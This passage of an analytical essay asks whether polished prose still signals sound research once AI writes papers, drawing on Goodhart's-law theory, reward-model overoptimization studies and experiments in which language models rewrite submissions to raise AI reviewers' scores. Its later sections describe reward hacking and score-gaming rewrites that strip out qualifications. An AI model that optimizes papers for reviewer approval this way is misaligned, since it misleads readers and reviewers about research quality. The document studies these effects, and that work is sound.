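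Some editors and reviewers recognize it, though. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, says in Marketplace's *AI in academic journal submissions is hurting the credibility of research itself* (2026) that AI makes articles sound better when the underlying argument isn't quite there. According to *Academic Reviewing Is Not Fun Anymore* (2026), the reviewer slhck used to reject papers that looked bad without studying the method, since nobody could have worked out what the authors had done. Now everything looks plausible, and finding the weak papers takes longer.

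But mediocre work isn't necessarily wrong. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* predicts a flood of papers that are technically correct but unexciting, and in *The Age of Academic Slop is Upon Us*, the blogger hegemon predicts political science papers that are methodologically sound but mostly not very interesting. A civil servant who needs a correct figure can use a dull paper. If these forecasts are right, she could trust most agent-written papers, but her reason would be that most of them are sound, not that they are polished.

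Polish can also let errors into a paper before it reaches any reviewer, by misleading the paper's own author. According to *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, reviewing a 200-line script that someone else wrote takes more focused effort than writing it, because it requires reconstructing the logic first. Even an honest researcher with a deadline will be tempted to skim what an AI agent produced and approve it because it looks plausible.

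### When clarity ends the inquiry

Kostakos's argument would make polish worthless as evidence. Nguyen, in *The seductions of clarity*, gives a reason to think it can also do harm. Nobody can investigate everything, so people need a rough way to decide when they have thought about something enough. Nguyen hypothesizes that they go by the feeling of clarity, so they keep thinking while a matter seems confusing and move on once it seems clear. He says the idea needs more empirical testing, although the experiments on fluency suggest the same thing.

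People can feel that they understand a subject when they don't. Someone who really understands it sees how the facts connect and can explain new cases easily. A manipulator only has to produce the feeling of doing this, and only until the audience stops investigating. Nguyen compares the result to a Potemkin village, which needs no houses behind its facades as long as visitors don't try to go in. The manipulator has an advantage over honest writers, who must stick to the facts even when they are untidy. In his 2022 address *Hostile Epistemology*, Nguyen credits this point to his mother, who told him that fast food was tastier than her cooking because the people who made it didn't have to care whether it was nutritious.

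This kind of exploitation doesn't have to be deliberate. A food company that tries out recipes and keeps whatever sells will end up exploiting people's weakness for sugar and salt. Nguyen's main examples are conspiracy theories and the single-number metrics that bureaucracies use, so applying his argument to research papers is an extension. In *The Easy Promise of Hidden Revelations*, the blogger hegemon similarly complains that AI prose often denies one description to announce a deeper one, and so has the form of an insight without the content.

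Nguyen accepts that fluency is often a useful guide, as Reber and Unkelbach argue, but objects that others can exploit it. A manipulator does best with subjects where people rarely discover their mistakes. A layperson with a bad theory of society may never find out that it is wrong, unlike engineers whose bad theory of bridges makes the bridges fall down.

The damage depends on which papers readers check. Suppose a reader of the 100 papers in the earlier example, 40 of them unsound, checks only the unpolished ones and catches every flaw in those. When 80% of the sound papers and 40% of the unsound ones are polished, she checks 36 papers and catches 24 of the 40 unsound ones. Once 95% of both kinds are polished, she checks only 5 papers, catches 2 unsound ones and misses the other 38 because they are polished.

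In *Hostile Epistemology*, Nguyen argues that limited minds can't do without such shortcuts, and that someone who drops one can at best replace it with another that leaves them vulnerable in a different way. When he buys alcohol, he assumes that the better the label looks, the worse the drink will be, because people with a background in marketing run so many of the new brands. For years this made him pass over a good local rye whose distiller had an artist in the family. He also suspects that some companies have started designing plain labels for buyers like him. He recommends a similar suspicion of ideas that seem too easy to accept.

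Kostakos's policy of ignoring polish is different from treating it as suspicious. Ignoring polish is right when it is equally common in sound and unsound papers, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 1. Suspicion is justified only when polish is more common in unsound papers. As a general rule, suspicion would penalize careful authors, while careless ones could avoid the penalty by asking a language model for a rougher draft.

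### Clear writing as an aid to checking

Even when polish isn't evidence of good research, clear writing can help readers find errors. In Pradhan and Goley's example, readers could catch the impossible confidence interval because the analyst also stated the sample size. Nobody could have caught the mistake if the analyst had written only that retention was about 75%.

Polish can be a signal, meaning that its presence alone is evidence that the research is sound, and it can also make the research easier to check. Checking takes more work when the text is longer or the reasoning has more steps. An author who explains the steps clearly saves the reader some of this work, even if the steps are wrong.

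Kostakos can reply that models will do the checking, and that rerunning an analysis is a better test than a tired reviewer skimming the methods section. He is probably right about arithmetic and code. But a model that reruns the code still needs a clear statement of what the code was for, or it will check only that the code runs correctly, not that it performs the right analysis. Kostakos also doesn't say who would audit the models.

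AI polish doesn't always make a text clear, either. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) reports that text from leading models contains more constructions known to take readers extra effort than paraphrases do. These include rare word sequences, verbs made from nouns, and relative clauses that leave out "that". The effects were smaller in essays than in conversations. Such prose can look professional and still make the work harder to check.

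If Nguyen is right, clear writing makes readers less likely to check a paper at all. The chance that a reader catches a flaw is the chance that she checks the paper times the chance that a check finds the flaw. Suppose she checks 50% of muddled papers and each check has a 30% chance of finding the flaw, so she catches 15% of flaws. If clear writing doubles that chance to 60% but she checks only 20% of clear papers, she catches 12%. With these made-up numbers, clear writing helps only if she checks more than 25% of clear papers. She can avoid the problem by deciding which papers to check before she sees how well they read.

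### What bad writing still shows

*More Versus Better* (2026), an analysis by editors of the journal *Organization Science*, found that submissions had risen 42% since ChatGPT's release while writing quality had declined. This conflicts with Kostakos's assumption that every submission now reads well.

Munger (2026), in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, wants editors to pay more attention to prose. Munger, a journal editor, received three review requests in two months for papers that he judged to be largely or substantially AI-generated, and that disclosed their use of AI incompletely or not at all. When he complained, the journals' editors said they would do nothing, in some cases because the publisher had ruled out enforcing the AI policy. He proposes that editors reject such papers without review because the prose isn't good enough, with no need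 to mention AI. He roughly estimates that sending a paper through review takes an editor 20 times as long as rejecting it immediately, not counting the reviewers' time. Gilman (2026), a magazine editor, takes a similar position in *Editors Shouldn't Care Whether Writers Are Using LLMs* and would also accept good writing however the author produced it.

Munger bases his case on editors' time and the standards academic prose should meet. He doesn't argue that badly written papers are more often wrong. They could be, though, for the same reason Kostakos gives for ignoring polish. If good prose takes almost no effort, an author who submits bad prose probably hasn't read it carefully, and may not have read the analysis carefully either.

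Suppose that 60 papers in 100 are sound, as before, and that 98% of sound papers and 92% of unsound ones are polished. A polished paper then has a 61.5% chance of being sound, barely above the starting 60%, while an unpolished paper has a 27% chance. A lack of polish can therefore be a strong warning even when polish is almost no evidence of soundness, although in this example only four or five papers in 100 are unpolished.

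Poor writing is a much stronger warning sign when the argument is faulty than when only the English is awkward. Mohammad Hosseini, an editor interviewed in Undark's *Will AI Help or Hinder Scientific Publishing?* (2026), says obviously AI-generated submissions are often incoherent, with abrupt jumps in logic. He also notes that non-native speakers are already at a disadvantage in science. The editor-in-chief of E-International Relations recalls in the site's *Reflections on Generative AI in Academic Writing* that poorly presented manuscripts, some by authors writing in a second language, could contain genuine insight. The site also published some pieces that were clearly part-generated by AI, because the editors saw value in them.

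### What readers turn to instead

A civil servant who stops judging papers by their writing still has to pick ten, and the easiest thing to check next is who wrote them. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) reports that the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel wants philosophy journals to reject AI-written submissions, partly because he thinks expert authorship is evidence that a text's view is worth thinking about.

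Where a paper comes from can be informative, as it was for the Chinese trials that Wu and colleagues checked. But relying on names disadvantages good researchers at obscure institutions, who could once show their ability by writing well. Names can also be abused. Nguyen gives degrees and university affiliations as examples of signs that people use to choose experts but that others can easily fake to non-experts.

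Kostakos doesn't say whether reviewers would know who wrote a brief. A journal could hide the names from reviewers, but that wouldn't help the civil servant, who sees them on every published paper.

She can do better by looking at the sample size and the p-value instead of the author's university. In Herzenstein and colleagues' study, the text added so little to such facts that even before language models, she would have lost very little by ignoring the prose.

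## The case for weighing polish by how it was produced

Kostakos wants reviewers to ignore the writing in every paper, because a language model could have produced any of it. On the third view, polish is still evidence, but its weight depends on how it was produced. Suppose two AI systems each write a hundred drafts of a paper and submit one. The first reruns the analysis behind every draft and discards the drafts whose numbers it can't reproduce. The second sends every draft to an AI reviewer and keeps the one with the highest score. Both could submit the same paper, word for word. A reader who knew how the paper was chosen should trust it more if the discarded drafts had failed a rerun than if they had only scored lower with the AI reviewer.

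The same distinction applies to human authors. A researcher who rewrites a rejected paper for one journal after another is also optimizing for approval.

The argument for this view comes from the theory of Goodhart's law, which also covers the cases in which a proxy survives optimization.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four kinds of failure: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In their basic setup, someone cares about a goal but can observe only a proxy for it, and accepts whatever scores above some threshold on that proxy. For an editor or reader, the goal is sound research and the proxy is polish.

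Regressional failure occurs because polish depends partly on the quality of the research and partly on other things, such as a talent for prose. A reader who picks the most polished papers therefore partly selects for writing talent. Suppose polish and quality both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5. The most polished 1% of papers then average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean on polish, but only 1.33 on quality. That is half of what picking by quality itself would give, but still much better than picking at random.

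Readers will be disappointed only if they expect the quality to match the polish. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, recommend a Bayes estimate, which pulls each score towards the average according to how noisy it is, and in this example halves it. The correction makes the reader's expectations accurate, but it doesn't make the chosen papers better, and it requires knowing the correlation. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a blog post, questions whether Goodhart's law was originally about regressional failure. Goodhart wrote about statistical regularities that collapse once people use them for control, whereas here a polished paper is still as likely to be good as it was before anyone selected by polish.

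In extremal failure, optimization pushes a measure beyond the range in which people learned how it relates to their goal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two versions. In one, the learned relationship was a simplification that worked well enough for ordinary cases. In the other, the relationship changes at the extremes, as when wind gauges read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. Herzenstein and colleagues found more numbers in studies that replicated, but the papers they studied were by authors who mostly used numbers when they had something to count. A paper with four numbers in every sentence would score very high on that feature, but nobody has evidence about whether such papers replicate.

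Demski and Garrabrant discuss a partial defence called quantilization, in which the reader chooses at random from the top fraction f of a set of options she trusts on the whole, instead of taking the top scorer. If polish makes the papers in that set look better than they are by at most c on average, the expected exaggeration for a paper chosen this way is at most c/f, because at worst all the exaggeration is in the top fraction. That limit is 2c for the more polished half and 100c for the top 1%. The civil servant could pick her ten papers at random from the more polished half of her pile. But the guarantee holds only if the pile is trustworthy on average, and she can't know that without knowing something about how the papers were produced.

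Causal failure happens when someone changes the proxy directly. Demski and Garrabrant give the example that carrying an umbrella won't make it rain, although umbrellas and rain go together. Manheim and Garrabrant call the simplest version metric manipulation. A teacher who alters test scores teaches the pupils nothing and makes the scores useless for measuring what they have learned. Similarly, rewriting a finished paper without changing the science, as Li and colleagues' language models did, makes its polish useless for judging the research.

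Polish can also lose its value as evidence when someone intervenes on a cause it shares with good research. Care is one such cause, because it improves both the analysis and the report. Suppose a university gives every research group a statistician who also edits the papers. The research improves, but the groups now differ much less in how much care their papers get. Polish was evidence of good research because of those differences, so readers can now infer less from it.

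When an AI system picks the best of a hundred drafts, whether the research improves depends on how the drafts differ. If they all report the same analysis, picking the one that reviewers like best can improve only the polish. If each draft reports a different experiment, the choice may also improve the quality of the research, though it may favour whichever experiment had the luckiest result.

In adversarial failure, an agent with other goals knows which proxy people rely on and manipulates it. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* considers this category too broad to be very useful, and it does overlap with the others, because an adversary can cause any of them. An author who hides a flaw is an adversary in this sense. Demski and Garrabrant expect the four failures to appear roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial as optimization gets stronger. A proxy that works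 under mild optimization may therefore fail under stronger optimization.

### How far selection can go

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, ask what happens as selection becomes stricter. Their model is

M = G + ξ

where G is the goal, M is the measure and ξ is the error. They list research papers among the things that people might select in this way. In most of their results the error is independent of the goal, so good and bad papers are equally likely to get any given amount of undeserved polish. They then look at the correlation between M and G among only the top-scoring papers.

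If the goal and the error both follow normal distributions, this correlation falls towards zero, but very slowly. These are the figures for the example above, in standard deviations from the mean of all papers:

| Papers kept | Average polish | Average quality | Correlation among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Most polished 10% | 1.75 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| Most polished 1% | 2.67 | 1.33 | 0.18 |
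| Most polished 0.1% | 3.37 | 1.68 | 0.15 |

Selecting more strictly for polish keeps yielding better papers. Within the selected group, however, polish is a poor guide to which papers are best. If a journal accepts only the most polished tenth of its submissions, readers can trust its papers more than the average submission, but they learn little from one published paper being more polished than another.

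Heavy-tailed errors, for which extreme values are not very rare, can make the correlation negative. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, which suits correctness, since a paper can't be more than entirely correct. A journal accepts papers that score at least 10 on polish, so a perfect paper needs an error of at least 9 to get in, and a worthless one needs at least 10. Normal errors that exceed a high bar usually exceed it only slightly. But if the errors follow a power law, their average above any high bar is a fixed multiple of the bar, for example 4/3. Perfect papers that get in then have an average error of 12, which with their quality of 1 gives an average score of 13. Worthless papers that get in have an average score of 13.3, all of it error, so the worse accepted papers are on average more polished.

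El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further optimization is useless and strong when it is harmful. In their power-law example with bounded quality, stricter selection first raises average quality, then lowers it back to the average of all papers. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the same limit for a broad class of heavy-tailed errors. They also prove that selection can raise average quality arbitrarily high when the errors have light enough tails and quality has no upper limit.

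For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how strict selection should be. If ρ is the correlation between measure and goal, it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller fraction than

√(1/ρ² − 1)

Even with a correlation of 0.9, this means keeping about half of all candidates. With 0.99 it means keeping at least 14%, and keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. No measure of polish correlates nearly that well with quality. But the limit depends on how quality and error are distributed. In another of their examples, where quality also follows a power law, selection becomes harmful only at about the top one in four million. If quality has a heavier tail than the error, an extreme score is an excellent sign of quality.

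So it matters a great deal whether the errors in polish have heavy tails. The closest evidence concerns reward models, which are AI models trained to score text as a human judge would. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that their scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the models' errors are light-tailed too, and an AI reviewer of research papers may behave differently.

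If undeserved polish is independent of a paper's quality, better papers are at least as likely as worse ones to pass any threshold for polish. The papers that pass are then at least as good on average as papers overall, even if undeserved polish has heavy tails, and the likelihood ratio of being polished, for good versus bad papers, can't drop below 1. Polished papers can be worse than average only if bad papers tend to get more undeserved polish.

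### When bad papers get more of the polish

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. They also sort the outcomes more finely, by what happens to the goal itself as the selection becomes extreme:

| Outcome | What happens under extreme selection |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The measure stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum |
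| Benign | The correlation fades to zero, but the goal still reaches its maximum |
| Weak | The goal stays below its maximum |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

The normal example in the previous table is benign because quality keeps rising while the correlation fades. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that normal errors stay benign even when they depend on the goal, as long as the goal varies more than the error does.

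That condition probably doesn't hold for polish. With independent errors, a correlation of 0.5 means that the error has three times the variance of quality. The average quality of papers with polish M is

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × M

where a is the variance of quality, b is the variance of the error, and c is their covariance, which is negative if worse papers get more undeserved polish. Setting a = 1 and b = 3 gives very different results depending on c:

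| Covariance c | Papers that get extra polish | Correlation of polish and quality | Average quality of the most polished 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | Mostly good ones | 0.82 | +2.18 |
| 0 | Good and bad alike | 0.50 | +1.33 |
| −1 | Mostly bad ones | 0 | 0 |
| −1.5 | Bad ones, even more so | −0.50 | −1.33 |

All four cases have the same spread of quality and of error. It is right to defer to polish when c is zero or positive, to ignore it when c is −1, and to be suspicious of it when c is −1.5. The covariance depends on how authors produce papers. It should be positive where careful researchers also take the most trouble over their reports. It could be negative where authors polish a paper until somebody accepts it, because weak papers would go through more rounds of polishing.

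Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed case in which low-quality items tend to get the largest errors. The average quality of the items above a threshold m then falls to its minimum in proportion to 1/m^(b − 1), where a larger b here means that the tail of the error thins out faster. Doubling the threshold divides the average quality by four if b is 3, and by eight if b is 4. Lighter tails therefore do more harm in this case, whereas heavy tails were the more harmful ones when errors were independent of quality. The example is meant to make a mathematical point, not to model publishing, but it shows that the harm depends on which papers get the largest errors as well as on how heavy the tails are.

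### What happened when researchers turned up the pressure

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the best-known measurements of how a proxy fails as optimization pressure increases, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores, which they called gold scores, as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, to predict which of two answers the gold model would prefer, and then optimized a language model's answers against a proxy. They did this either by generating n answers and keeping the one the proxy scored highest (best-of-n) or by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model itself to get higher proxy scores.

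The proxy score kept rising as they optimized harder. The gold score rose too, but then peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. Writing d for its square root, they fitted these curves to the gain in gold score, R:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

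The constants α and β depend on the proxy. In the best-of-n curve, α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how quickly that rate falls. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). The gain is gone by d = α/β, and beyond that the answers are worse than unoptimized ones. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

They attributed the eventual decline mainly to extremal failure and gave an example that resembles polish. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy learns to reward length, and optimization then produces answers longer than anyone wants. They had seen this in other experiments. They thought their models were too weak for adversarial failure and warned that the curves might not hold once models were capable of it.

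The curves mean that a reader of research needs to know how strongly an AI system was optimized for approval, not just whether it was. Mild pressure from reviewers may well improve its papers, but too much does harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a formal version of this called Goldilocks' law. Even with limited information about the true goal, some proxy makes an agent useful if its capabilities are sufficiently constrained. But a sufficiently capable agent pursuing an imperfect proxy causes a catastrophe.

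Later researchers confirmed the rise and fall but revised some details. Some newer training methods use human preferences directly, without a separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall with three such methods, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. The reinforcement learning formula fitted their results well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well, so the formula's logarithm may not mean much. Performance often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the training data.

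Rafailov and colleagues also disagree with Gao and colleagues about the effect of model size. Gao and colleagues compared two sizes of language model and found that both overoptimized to about the same extent. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, got worse almost immediately, while the largest, with 6.9 billion, held up much better. The smaller models also relied more heavily on simple features such as length.

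Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on more data could withstand more optimization, but had no clean formula for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If N is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log N, K)

Once K reaches about log N, further optimization brings no gain and may do harm. In the experiments, which used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the predicted dependence on N explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak score, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. The formula implies that training a paper-writing system on 2 million reviewer verdicts instead of 20,000 would raise the limit on its improvement by only about a fifth. Collecting fresh feedback as the system changes also helps, but the survey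 *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports diminishing returns from each new round.

All these experiments treat the judge's verdict as the truth and study what goes wrong when a proxy imitates the judge imperfectly, so they leave out the judge's own mistakes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that human judges make mistakes, for example by choosing an answer that only appears to be what they want. A reviewer who approves of a paper because it looks careful is making this mistake. A system could predict reviewers' approval perfectly, show no overoptimization by Gao and colleagues' measure, and still write papers that are wrong.

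### When polish counts against a paper

Suppose instead that authors revise each of the same 100 papers, 60 of them sound, until a reviewer is satisfied. Reviewers accept most of the sound papers early, so some never get a final polish, while authors have to keep rewriting the unsound ones. As a result, 70% of the sound papers and 90% of the unsound ones are polished.

| | Sound | Unsound | Total | Share that is sound |
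|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished | 42 | 36 | 78 | 54% |
| Unpolished | 18 | 4 | 22 | 82% |
| All papers | 60 | 40 | 100 | 60% |

The likelihood ratio is 70/90, or 0.78. Seeing that a paper is polished lowers the chance that it is sound from 60% to 54%, while seeing that it isn't polished raises the chance to 82%. A reader who trusted every polished paper would do worse than if she had picked papers at random, but she would probably not notice anything wrong with her method, because more than half of the polished papers are still sound.

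These percentages are invented. A similar reversal may already exist among preprints written with a language model's help, where more complex writing was associated with lower peer-judged merit.

### Readers who don't know the process

The obvious objection is that readers rarely know how a paper was produced. The civil servant's PDF doesn't show how many drafts the authors discarded or why. Authors may not disclose that they used a language model, as Munger found.

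*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) raises a deeper version of this problem for general-purpose AI systems. Whether optimization stays benign depends on the tails of the error, which nobody can observe without a mathematical description of the goal. Nobody has such a description of what people want, so the paper concludes that even developers can't know in advance at what point further optimization becomes harmful.

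Correctness is an easier goal than satisfying human preferences, because people can check it in a sample of papers, as SCORE's researchers and the journal *Anaesthesia* did. Such a sample gives the likelihood ratio of polish directly, without requiring any knowledge of tails. But the sampled papers must have been produced in the same way as the ones the reader is judging, which is a problem whenever authors have just changed their tools.

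A reader who can't tell how a paper was produced can still use a rough estimate of what share of papers are produced each way. Suppose half the papers she sees are like those in the original example, where 80% of sound papers and 40% of unsound ones were polished. The other half come from authors who revise until a reviewer is satisfied. In both halves, 60% of the papers are sound.

| Chance that a paper is sound | Original process | Revised until approved | Reader can't tell which |
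|---|---|---|---|
| Polished | 75% | 54% | 63% |
| Unpolished | 33% | 82% | 52% |

If she doesn't know which process produced a paper, she should treat its polish as very weak evidence in its favour. With these numbers, polish counts in a paper's favour until two-thirds of all papers come from authors who revise for approval, and against it beyond that. So the objection doesn't defeat the conditional view, because she can still use that view to decide how much weight to give polish when she is uncertain. But the table also shows that she would choose better if she could tell the two processes apart. She could then choose polished papers from one and unpolished papers from the other, and about 77% of her choices would be sound instead of 63%.

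Some information about how a paper was produced, such as its date, is easy to get. A paper from 2015 can't have been written with ChatGPT, so the likelihood ratio of about 1.7 that Herzenstein and colleagues' results imply for writing style is still a reasonable guide to it. For a paper from 2026, a reader would need a recent sample of checked papers from the same field, or at least a good idea of what its authors had to do to get it accepted.

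## Does optimizing for reviewer approval break the link?

Researchers have studied four kinds of pressure that could change the value of polish as evidence. From weakest to strongest, they are a reduction in the effort of writing, rewriting a finished paper for a better score, choosing the best-scoring of many drafts, and training an AI system on approval. Most results point to a weaker link between polish and good research, with a likelihood ratio closer to 1. Only the work on reduced writing effort has found a reversed link in real papers, and it measured quality by publication and review scores, not correctness.

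### Cheaper writing

Language models make prose easy to produce, and this affects even papers whose authors aren't trying to please a particular reviewer. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, December 2025) looked for the effects in 2.1 million preprints, which are manuscripts posted online before peer review. To find papers written with a model's help, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the word frequencies of the originals and the rewrites. They counted a later paper as AI-assisted if its abstract looked more like the rewrites than the originals.

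AI-assisted papers used more complex language than papers with no sign of AI help. More complex language went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference for papers with no sign of AI help, but with a lower chance for AI-assisted ones. The researchers found the same reversal when they measured promotional language instead of complexity. It also appeared in 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a large machine learning conference, where they used reviewers' scores in place of publication.

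Publication is a doubtful stand-in for correctness, because the same style can apparently help a paper get published and be a bad sign for its findings. In papers written without AI, promotional language was associated with publication, but Herzenstein and colleagues found that upbeat words were more common in studies that failed to replicate. The word lists and fields differ, so the two results may not be about quite the same thing.

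The study has other limits. The researchers counted publications only up to June 2024, so a preprint from that spring had at most a few months to get through peer review. They adjusted for the month of posting, and the conference scores avoid the problem. They ran their detector only on abstracts, and it probably missed authors who heavily edited the model's text. Most importantly, authors chose whether to use a model, so the study can't show that using one caused the reversal.

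Data from a single journal suggest another explanation. The editors behind *More Versus Better* examined all 6,957 first submissions to *Organization Science* between January 2021 and February 2026. They used a detection tool called Pangram to estimate how much of each abstract came from AI. These are the results for papers submitted after ChatGPT's release:

| AI score of the abstract | Papers | Average readability (standard deviations) | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
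|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | +0.04 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | −0.33 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | −0.61 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | −1.27 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Abstracts with more AI text were harder to read, and papers whose abstracts scored above 30% for AI text also did much worse with editors. If the preprints followed the same pattern, the most complex AI-assisted papers would be those whose authors used the model for most of the writing. Those authors may also have used it for much of the thinking. Complex prose would then be a sign of weaker research in this group, even if the complexity itself did no harm.

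The editors' comparison of papers by the same author fits this explanation. Across all authors, a high AI score went with rejection, but within one author's papers the score no longer predicted the decision to a statistically significant degree. Perhaps the authors who rely heavily on AI tend to submit weaker papers anyway. (Few authors will have submitted both kinds of paper, though, so the comparison could also have missed a real effect.)

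Incentives seem to matter too. The editors looked for business schools that had sharply increased their output in certain journals after a ranking based on those journals began in 2005. They took this as a sign that a school rewards publication counts. After ChatGPT's release, submissions with AI scores above 15% rose more from these schools than from similar ones that hadn't responded to the ranking. Extra papers also add to reviewers' workload. In the model in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a heavier workload can push reviewers towards superficial checks.

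If authors of weak papers do rely on AI more than authors of strong ones, that would meet the condition for a reversed link.

### One readability score, two readings

Both studies measured prose with the Flesch Reading Ease score. The *Science* study treated a low score as a sign of complexity, which earlier research had linked to merit, while the *Organization Science* editors treated it as a sign of bad writing. The editors therefore reported a decline in quality when the average score fell by 1.28 standard deviations between January 2021 and January 2026.

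The formula is

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A text with 25 words per sentence and 1.9 syllables per word scores 20.7 on the Flesch Reading Ease formula. Adding a tenth of a syllable to the average word lowers the score by 8.5 points, about as much as adding eight words to every sentence. The formula uses only these two averages, so shuffling the words within each sentence would turn the text into gibberish without changing its score.

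So the score penalizes long words whether or not they are needed, which means it doesn't measure clarity or polish. A statistician who writes "heteroscedasticity" because the data have it loses points, and so does a language model that writes "operationalization" where "measure" would do. If human authors mostly use long words because the content requires them, and AI-heavy papers mostly use them as padding, complexity could be a good sign in human-written papers and a bad sign in AI-heavy ones, but neither study tested this.

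The studies partly conflict on whether readable prose is a good sign. At *Organization Science*, a manuscript one standard deviation more readable than another was 2.3 percentage points less likely to be rejected without review, after allowing for its AI score, the authors' location, the editor and the date. That effect is small, and the whole decline in readability since 2021 would account for only about 3 percentage points of extra rejections. Among preprints without AI help, the less readable papers did better. Both results could be right, since one concerns a single management journal and the other concerns publication anywhere, in fields from physics to law.

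They agree that AI-heavy text is denser and that, in papers with a lot of it, denser text is associated with worse judgments from reviewers and editors.

The other style measures in the *Organization Science* data are more relevant to polish. AI-heavy abstracts had less hedging, fewer passive constructions and more specific details such as numbers. Herzenstein and colleagues had found more numbers and more words of certainty in studies that replicated. AI drafting therefore seems to give papers some of the features that used to distinguish replicable work, yet editors rejected these papers more often. This is a bigger concern than low Flesch scores for readers who have learned to trust concrete detail.

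These results may already be out of date. Cohen points out in *AI is flooding peer review* that much of the AI text at *Organization Science* probably came from older models such as GPT-4, which wrote more clumsily than their successors. The preprint data end in June 2024. If newer models write more readable prose and more researchers with strong papers start to use them, the reversal would weaken or disappear.

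### Rewriting for a better score

An author who rewrites a paper to raise its score is aiming at the reviewer directly. Li and colleagues studied this pressure by experiment, which rules out differences between authors as an explanation. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, produced 4,080 rewrites of the 120 conference submissions, and five AI reviewers scored them on a scale where 6 means acceptable. For each of six features, the rewriters made one version that played it up and one that played it down. These are the average changes in score:

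| Feature | Played up | Played down |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable comparisons in the evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Claims of novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Signposting of contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Technical, formal expression | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Complex vocabulary and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 |

The gain of 0.93 was the largest for any combination of rewriter, reviewer and instructions. The typical gain from emphasizing the evidence was about a third of that, which could still matter for a borderline paper. The chance of a score of 6 or more differed by 13 percentage points between the version that emphasized the evidence and the one that downplayed it.

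Complex language, the main feature examined in the preprint study, made almost no difference. This is another reason to doubt that complexity itself caused the reversal in that study, although AI reviewers may respond to complexity differently from human reviewers.

Playing down novelty or narrowing the claims lowered the reviewers' score for a paper more than playing them up raised it. An author who follows the scores will therefore remove qualifications, including those that a careful reader needs.

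Li and colleagues also gave the reviewers stricter instructions, which demanded concrete evidence for high ratings and warned against rewarding presentation. Scores fell by 1.36 points on average, but the reviewers did not become consistently less sensitive to the rewriting. When a rewrite changed the overall score, the ratings for soundness and contribution usually moved with it more than the rating for presentation did, so an editor who ignored the presentation rating would leave most of the effect in place.

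More effort brought uneven gains. When the rewriters played up all six features at once, Opus 4.8 raised scores by 0.38 on average and GPT-5.5 by only 0.03. Under the standard instructions, a second round of rewriting increased Opus 4.8's gain from 0.29 to 0.41, and a third added little. Showing the rewriter a review of its own draft worked no better than asking it to rewrite again. The gains levelled off at a much lower point than Gao and colleagues saw when they optimized a language model's answers directly, presumably because the rewriters were not allowed to change the science.

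Whether rewriting weakens the link or reverses it depends on which papers gain most. Li and colleagues had human ratings for the original submissions, so they could compare:

| Human rating of the original | Average gain from playing up all six features |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | +0.28 |
| 4 to 5 | +0.23 |
| 6 to 7 | +0.10 |

Weak papers gained slightly more, but the extra 0.18 points are tiny next to the gap of three or more points between human reviewers' scores for the top and bottom groups. Rewriting on this scale makes AI scores a little less informative, but it doesn't make bad papers look better than good ones, even if only the bad papers are rewritten.

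Some rewrites may have changed the science slightly, because the rewriters could reword captions and the discussion of results, and software checked only things like citations, labels and code. Most papers also got only one review of each version from each reviewer.

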